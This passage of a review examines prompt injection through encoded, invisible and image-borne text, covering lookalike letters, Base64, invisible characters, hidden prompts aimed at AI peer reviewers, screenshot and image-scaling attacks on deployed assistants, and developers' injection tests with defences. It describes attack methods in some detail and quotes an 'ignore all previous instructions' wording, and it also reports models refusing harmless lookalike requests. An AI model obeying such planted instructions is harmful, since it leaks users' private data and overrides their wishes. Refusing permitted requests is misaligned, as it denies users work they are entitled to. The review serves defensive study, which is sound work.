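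| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, lookalikes | Harmless, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written with lookalike letters, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Qwen still refused harmful requests 61 percentage points more often than harmless ones. In a test with only harmful requests, all four models would look about equally safe against lookalike letters.

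Part of this reaction came from the wording around the request. Prompts in such tests usually include a notice that encoded text follows. When the researchers put this notice around plain text, Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. The notice had almost no effect on Qwen, where the altered letters caused the change.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu that its developers had published from different stages of training. From the first stage to the last, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with lookalike letters. Safety training carried over to the disguised text, but the difference there remained about 35 points smaller. This is a milder form of mismatched generalisation than a complete failure to transfer. The evidence comes from one family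 of small models, and the researchers make no claim about frontier systems.

### Encoded instructions from third parties

Fewer studies have measured whether models obey encoded instructions planted by a stranger. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), planted Base64 instructions succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B without a defence. This is surprising because Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested, including one of the same family and size, could read Base64 reliably. The two groups used different messages and measures, and a short command may be easier to decode than a full request.

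*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested invisible characters on five commercial models. Each prompt contained a visible trivia question and an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Some tests gave the model a tool for running Python code, which can decode such characters exactly. Some tests also included a hint in the system message, ranging from a mention of the hidden characters to full decoding rules. The table shows how often the models gave only the hidden answer, averaged over all hint levels.

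| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |

The averages do not show how much the results depended on the hints. Without a hint or the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rates ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, they reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and code.

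Someone who controls only a web page or an email cannot add a hint to the system message. A model might also reasonably take a hint in the developer's own message as a sign that the developer wants the hidden instruction followed. The highest rates therefore measure what models can decode when prompted, as Graves acknowledges, and the rates without hints are closer to the risk from an ordinary web page.

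The models also differed in which encoded instructions they followed. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in binary and almost none of those in the invisible alphabet. Claude Opus 4 followed 48% to 68% of those in binary and all of those in the invisible alphabet. A defence tested on only one model and one encoding could therefore look much more effective than it is.

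*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a public contest in which 464 participants, competing for money, made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 leading models of 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Attempts that encoded or hid text succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts and 4.3% for the most successful strategy, which planted fake reasoning. Most attempts combined several strategies, so these rates do not isolate the effect of encoding, but they don't suggest that it was especially effective.

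*AttackEval* (2026) instead ranks encoding and similar disguises first among the injection methods it tested. It used a simulated system, whereas contestants attacked real models and could keep revising their attacks, so the contest is probably a better guide to how those models respond.

### Are stronger models more exposed?

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would be open to more of these attacks because they could decode more. The obvious reply is that a stronger model may also be better at recognising that it should not follow the decoded instruction. Both effects are part of the success rate:

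p = r × f

The success rate of an attack that uses encoded instructions is r × f, where r is the share of instructions that the model decodes and f is the share of decoded instructions that it follows. In an invented example, a weak model decodes 10% of the instructions and follows half of those, so 5% of attacks succeed. A stronger model decodes 90% and follows 20% of those, which raises the success rate to 18%. If better training then cuts f to 2%, the success rate falls to 1.8%, although the model still decodes 90% of the instructions.

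There is good evidence, mostly from jailbreaks, that r rises. GPT-4 could read Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, although most of the jailbreaks they tested did not get past Anthropic's separate classifier. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cipher jailbreaks that once required extra training now work through ordinary access to frontier models.

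Whether a model that reads encoded text better also gives more harmful answers depends on the encoding. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) found that the larger Llama 3.1 models were less safe on a set of 50 encoded harmful requests, but that the two Qwen2.5 models gave harmful answers at similar rates with Base64 despite their difference in size.

In the contest, models' capability was not clearly related to their vulnerability to planted instructions. Dziemian and colleagues compared the share of attacks that succeeded against each model with the model's score on a difficult science test. The correlation was −0.31, so stronger models tended to be slightly more resistant, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the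 strongest model was also the most resistant, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores and attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, so how developers train a model seems to matter more than its general ability.

Most of these attacks were in readable text, so the contest mainly tested whether models follow instructions they can read. The invisible-character tests also measure whether models can decode the text. In those tests, GPT-5.2 followed far more hidden instructions than the weaker GPT-4o-mini once it could run code. This fits the prediction, though the result depended largely on the hints. Running code also makes decoding depend less on a model's ability, since Haiku 4.5 went from almost no successes to nearly half by running a short program.

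Graves also has some evidence on recognition. In some tests, the hidden text told the model to ignore all previous instructions instead of simply asking for a word. This wording lowered the success rate from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% on GPT-5.2, which suggests that both models had learned to resist it. On Claude Sonnet 4 the rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, but this increase probably comes from how the results were averaged. The override wording always came with full decoding rules, while the averages for the milder wording appear to include tests without hints. Without those tests, Sonnet's rate for the milder wording would be between about 62% and 66%.

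The prediction is therefore right about the change from a model that cannot read a code to one that can. Among models that can read the code, more ability does not necessarily mean more risk. To find out whether it does for injections, researchers would have to measure r and f separately on a range of models, with no hints from the developer.

### Instructions to AI reviewers

Hidden text in a document is available to the model but invisible to a person, the reverse of PDF spam, which a person could read and the filter could not. A PDF file stores characters along with directions for drawing them. Software that extracts the text usually collects the characters and ignores their colour and size, so white words on a white page reach the model like any others.

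Some researchers have hidden text in their manuscripts to influence peer review, in which other scientists judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers give manuscripts to a language model, although venues often forbid it. In mid-2025, readers found preprints (manuscripts that authors post online before review) containing hidden instructions to such models. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least ten that contained only a demand for a positive review. Three others contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and three contained an outline of strengths for the model to praise.

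Hidden prompts in real preprints show that authors tried to influence AI-written reviews, but not how often reviewers' models obeyed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added a similar prompt to papers and asked GPT-4o to review each one five times. The model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. Its reviews were positive, but they were just as positive without the prompt.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested hidden prompts on 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. He converted each PDF to text, had several models review versions with and without a hidden prompt, and compared the results with human reviews. He concluded that even simple prompts create a high risk of manipulation. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews, also describes experiments in which carefully designed hidden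 prompts reliably changed a review's tone.

These findings are compatible. If a model already gives nearly every paper a high score, a request for praise can't raise the score much. A prompt designed for the purpose may also work where a copied one fails. Tests would be more informative if they used papers that the model rates poorly, or measured whether the prompt raised a paper's ranking.

In September 2025, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) noted that many conferences and publishers did not explicitly treat hidden prompts as misconduct, but ICLR's policy for 2026 does, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

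### Comparing the page with its text

One way to find hidden text is to compare what the page shows with what the file contains. A program draws each page as an image, runs OCR on it and aligns the result with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. *ChatGPT* describes a detector based on such mismatches, which passes any hidden content it finds to a second program that checks for instructions.

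The comparison has to allow for some differences, because OCR misreads words, especially in formulas and small captions, and files may contain legitimate text that is not visible, such as descriptions of figures for blind readers. Suppose extraction gives 600 words for a page and OCR misses 30 of them. The 30 words are probably reading errors if they are scattered over the page, but probably hidden text if they form two complete sentences in the middle of a blank margin. The second check then has to determine whether those sentences are an instruction.

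The method also assumes that the OCR program and the person can read the same text. Off-white text like Goodside's could be too faint for a person but clear enough for OCR, so the two versions would match and the detector would report nothing. A program could also compare the text's colour with its background, but it would need a threshold for what counts as readable. None of the peer-review studies described here gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for this comparison.

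### Decoding before filtering

Normalisation means converting content into a standard form before a filter checks it. A program might decode Base64, replace lookalike letters with ordinary ones and remove invisible characters, so that the filter receives text like the examples it was trained on. VBSF applied the same idea to email by rendering the whole message before reading it.

A decoder works only on the codes its developer anticipated. A Base64 decoder leaves ROT13 unchanged, and attackers can also nest encodings. With ten encodings in up to three layers, there are 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,110 possible sequences, although a good decoder could rule out many of them early. Other disguises have no standard decoder. *SoK* lists instructions split into harmless fragments, code words that the message defines, and puzzles whose answer is the instruction.

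Defences inside the model can also fail to stop encoded instructions. *Readable Before Actionable* tested a defence against injections that shifts the model's activations in a fixed direction, a simpler form of the steering in ARGUS. A direction learned from ordinary tool outputs reduced the success rate of Base64 instructions only from 45.2% to 39.1%, while one fitted to disguised text reduced it to 25.1%.

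Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard model of equal ability could decode new ciphers without a list of known ones, but would cost much more to run than a simple filter. It would also need the same tools, since a model that can run code can decode text that a guard without that ability cannot. Blocking everything the guard cannot read would be cheaper, but programs legitimately exchange a great deal of Base64, and *AttackEval* warns that flagging all heavily encoded content would cause many false positives.

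Invisible characters are easier to deal with, because a program can delete them without decoding them. They have to be deleted from the text the model receives, since checking a cleaned copy and then passing on the original would leave the instruction in place. Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because some Indic scripts and emoji depend on invisible joining characters. Graves therefore recommends removing all characters from the disused alphabet, but only suspicious sequences of the other invisible characters.

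Rendering a document and giving the model only what appears on the page also removes hidden text, whatever its wording. Pictionary would remove invisible characters when it draws a tool's output as an image, but a line of Base64 would remain, and the model could still decode it. White text from a PDF would also survive, because the extracted words reach Pictionary without their colour and it would draw them in black.

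## Reports from deployed assistants and developers' own tests

A deployed assistant combines a model with software that resizes pictures, displays links and approves actions. This software can hide a planted instruction from the user, and it affects how much damage the instruction does if the model obeys it. Since 2023, security researchers have shown several products acting on instructions in pictures. Some developers now publish injection tests of their own models.

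### A web address that carried a conversation

Rehberger's robot cartoon was the most serious of the 2023 demonstrations on GPT-4V because it leaked private data to an outside server. The leak depended on the chat software, which sent the data when it tried to load a picture from a web address that GPT-4V had written.

OpenAI could have prevented the leak without changing the model, by refusing to load pictures from unknown servers. Rehberger had reported this weakness to the company in April 2023, and Willison was surprised that it could still be exploited in October. Willison's post doesn't mention a fix.

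Willison's examples were all demonstrations, with no victims. One of them, by Daniel Feldman, used a picture of a résumé. It is closer to a plausible attack than the others, because a job applicant has a reason to influence an employer's assistant and the employer would upload the file.

### Screenshots in an AI browser

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can answer questions about screenshots of web pages. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a page could hide instructions to this assistant in faint light blue text on a yellow background. A user who took a screenshot would probably not notice the text, but the assistant treated it as a command and used its browser tools to follow it.

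Such an assistant works inside a browser where the user may be logged in to email or a bank. Websites normally cannot read one another's data, but the assistant can move between them with the user's permissions. An instruction on one page could therefore cause the assistant to access private information on another.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet extracted the text from the screenshot and passed it to the model with the user's question. They could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they were right, the model received the instruction as text, and any tendency to ignore instructions in images would have given no protection.

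The same disclosure describes an attack on a browser called Fellou that required no image. When a user asked Fellou to visit a page, it sent the page's visible text to the model, and instructions in that text could override what the user wanted. Chaikin and Sahib trace both the Fellou and Comet cases to a failure to keep the user's words separate from the content of the page. The screenshot in the Comet case was therefore only one possible way for page content to gain the user's authority.

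Two Brave researchers reported the Comet problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October, without mentioning a fix. Brave makes a competing browser and was planning its own assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, although the post describes injection as a problem for all AI browsers. The post presents the researchers' demonstration and reports no attacks on Comet's users.

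### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated on several products that a picture can look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. A program that reduces a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512 in this way keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can make the small picture show anything by changing those pixels and leaving the other 15 out of 16 as they were.

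Other methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 and weights some more heavily than others. Trail of Bits chose pictures with large dark areas and altered the pixels there, especially those with the most weight. When the pictures were shrunk, the dark background turned red and black letters stood out against it.

Products use different methods, and the same method varies between software libraries. The researchers therefore first sent each product test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles. The blurring and false patterns in the results usually revealed which method the product used, so the researchers could choose a suitable attack.

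Their main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to the automation service Zapier. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the model followed instructions that appeared in the smaller version and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI's default configuration for Zapier approved every tool call without asking the user.

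Gemini CLI showed no preview of the picture, and Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead of the version the model received. Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. It gives no success rates and reports no changes by Google or Genspark. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the work, extends the idea to audio processing.

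This attack can also defeat a guard that runs OCR on the uploaded file, because the guard reads the harmless large picture while the model reads the small one. To prevent this, the guard must check the exact pixels that the model will receive.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image the model receives. It says a broader and stronger protection is to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation works however the instruction arrived, but only if users read the request before approving it.

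### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. After Claude Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, VentureBeat compared developers' published injection tests and found that Anthropic's card covered four surfaces, or types of working environment. OpenAI had published a test on one surface for GPT-5.5, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.

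In its system card for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separate tests of coding, computer use (operating a graphical screen) and browser use. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. For browser use, professional testers wrote the attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models wrote out their reasoning and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

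| Surface | Scenarios and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40, with 200 attempts | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14, with 200 attempts | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser use | 129, with 10 attempts | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

Both models faced the same test in each row, so their results within a row are comparable. Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces. Comparisons between rows are much less informative because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts differ.

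The choice of measure can change how the surfaces compare. On Opus 5, individual attempts succeeded about equally often in coding and computer use. But the 45 or so successful coding attempts were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the 15 or so successes in computer use all came from a single scenario out of 14. Coding therefore looks more than four times as vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke.

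The coding and computer-use attacks were also optimised differently. Shade optimised its coding attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker on Opus 5. An attacker optimised against Opus 5 itself might have done better. Shade optimised its computer-use attacks directly on the test scenarios.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have fewer advantages than attackers in tests, because they do not know the details of the system and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The measured rates could therefore overstate the risk from an ordinary web page, although an attacker with more time or better methods could succeed more often.

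### Screens, web pages and the effect of pictures

A higher attack success rate on screens does not by itself show that pictures are more dangerous than text. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but that 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt when the model operated a screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate on screens was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The article describes the coding and screen results as coming from the same attack on different surfaces. But the Opus 5 tests used separate scenarios for coding and screens, and if the earlier tests did too, the attacks and tasks differed as well as the type of input.

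The Opus 5 card gives reason to doubt a simple explanation based on pictures, because a single setting, whether the model writes out its reasoning, can have a large effect. Without safeguards, browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model wrote out its reasoning and 17.8% when it did not. In coding, attacks succeeded less often with written reasoning (7.03%) than without it (17.44%).

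Models also differ in whether they are weaker against browser attacks or computer-use attacks. Claude Mythos 5 obeyed 29.7% of browser attacks and 0.82% of computer-use attacks. Claude Sonnet 5, tested on the same scenarios with its reasoning on, obeyed 0.93% and 2.25%. If pictures were always harder to resist than text, and one surface used more of them, both models should have done worse on that surface. Differences in training or in how the models approach the tasks could explain the reversal.

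The browser test most resembles the Comet case because some of its attacks reached the model in screenshots. Others reached the model when it read the page's content, and Anthropic reports one combined figure for both. To isolate the effect of the screenshot, a developer would have to show the model the same page and instruction both ways, for the same user task. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on research benchmarks, but it can't be made from the published browser figures.

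The card also defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results. In the demonstrations on GPT-4V and Gemini CLI, the user uploaded the picture, and in the one on Comet, the user took the screenshot. A model could do well on Anthropic's three tests and still treat the words in an uploaded picture as the user's own.

### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic's safeguards include probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts. In the tests of Opus 4.8 with reasoning, the probes reduced successful attack attempts by 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. For Sonnet 5, the reductions were 71% and 35%. The probes may be worse at recognising instructions on screens than in text, but the evidence is weak because the attacks also differed between the two tests, and the reductions for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are based on few successful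 attempts.

The browser product has another safeguard called auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Unlike a filter for pictures, the classifier does not need to find the instruction, because an unauthorised bank transfer is the same action whether the instruction came from text, a screenshot or a recording.

With auto mode on, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from this result. But attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but does not say whether the testers refined their attacks against auto mode itself. It also does not report how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions in this test.

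The quality of safeguards made a large difference in an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The 8.0% rate cannot be compared directly with the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic used different attacks and numbers of attempts in the two tests.

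### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of injection test. In the first, which uses the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, which could make the model especially good at resisting attacks of this kind. OpenAI says that half of its fixed jailbreak test prompts came from an attacker it had not used in training, but it makes no similar statement about its injection tests.

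The second is a fixed set of 1,810 attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools, that Gray Swan selected from its public contests. With safeguards on, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI pools these results, so they do not show how Astra compares across surfaces or how often it obeys instructions in pictures. Astra's card has a vision section, but its tests combine text and images to make requests the model should refuse. Like the FigStep tests, they measure resistance to harmful users.

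Anthropic tested Opus 5, without safeguards, on a related set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks and reports a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. This figure cannot be compared directly with those in OpenAI's card, so it does not show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, but the two companies used different attacks and may have tested Sol with different safeguards.

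The 15 attempts also were not independent. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported 20.0%.

OpenAI also gave Astra and Sol a browsing task with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate reflects that design and is not an estimate of how often Sol would obey instructions on an ordinary website.

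The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant. But the card's summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow at least some kinds of malicious instructions. In coding and computer-use tests without extra safeguards, it also refused harmful users' requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though that result is not evidence about planted instructions.

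### Why there is no figure like those for spam

Symantec estimated image spam's share by collecting large numbers of real messages and counting those with and without pictures. A comparable figure for planted instructions would require sampling what assistants receive in ordinary use and counting the instructions in each modality. Neither the disclosures about GPT-4V, Comet and the Google products nor the injection results for Opus 5 and Astra include such a count.

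A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a particular product, but the researcher chooses the picture and often the product's settings. Ten more demonstrations might mean that attacks had become common, or only that more researchers were looking. A developer's test has a known number of attempts, but the developer or its contractors made them all. A 0.5% success rate means that one test attack in 200 worked, and it does not measure how many real pictures contain instructions.

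People plant instructions in real documents, such as the prompts found hidden in manuscripts. Readers could find those prompts because they were text in public files, but nobody can search the images that users upload to private conversations in the same way.

The absence of reported abuse is hard to interpret too. The number of reports one would expect is

R = N × q × p × d

where N is the number of pictures that assistants process, q is the share with planted instructions, p is the share of those instructions that the models obey, and d is the share of successful attacks that somebody notices and reports. Suppose assistants process 10 million pictures and one in 100,000 contains an instruction. If models obey 2% of these 100 instructions and people report 5% of the successes, the expected number of reports is 0.1. If there are ten times as many planted instructions but people report only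 0.5% of the successes, the expected number is still 0.1.

People could easily be reporting only a small share of these attacks. A victim of the Comet or image-scaling attacks would see an ordinary picture and might never connect it with a missing file or a leaked calendar, whereas recipients of image spam saw the advertisement and could complain about it.

Developers can count hidden instructions more easily than outsiders can, because their safeguards already inspect what agents read. But someone would have to check what the safeguards flag, because false alarms can far outnumber real cases when attacks are rare. Even then, the count would omit any instructions the safeguards missed, just as Hovland's count of rejected mail omitted the image spam that his filter let through.
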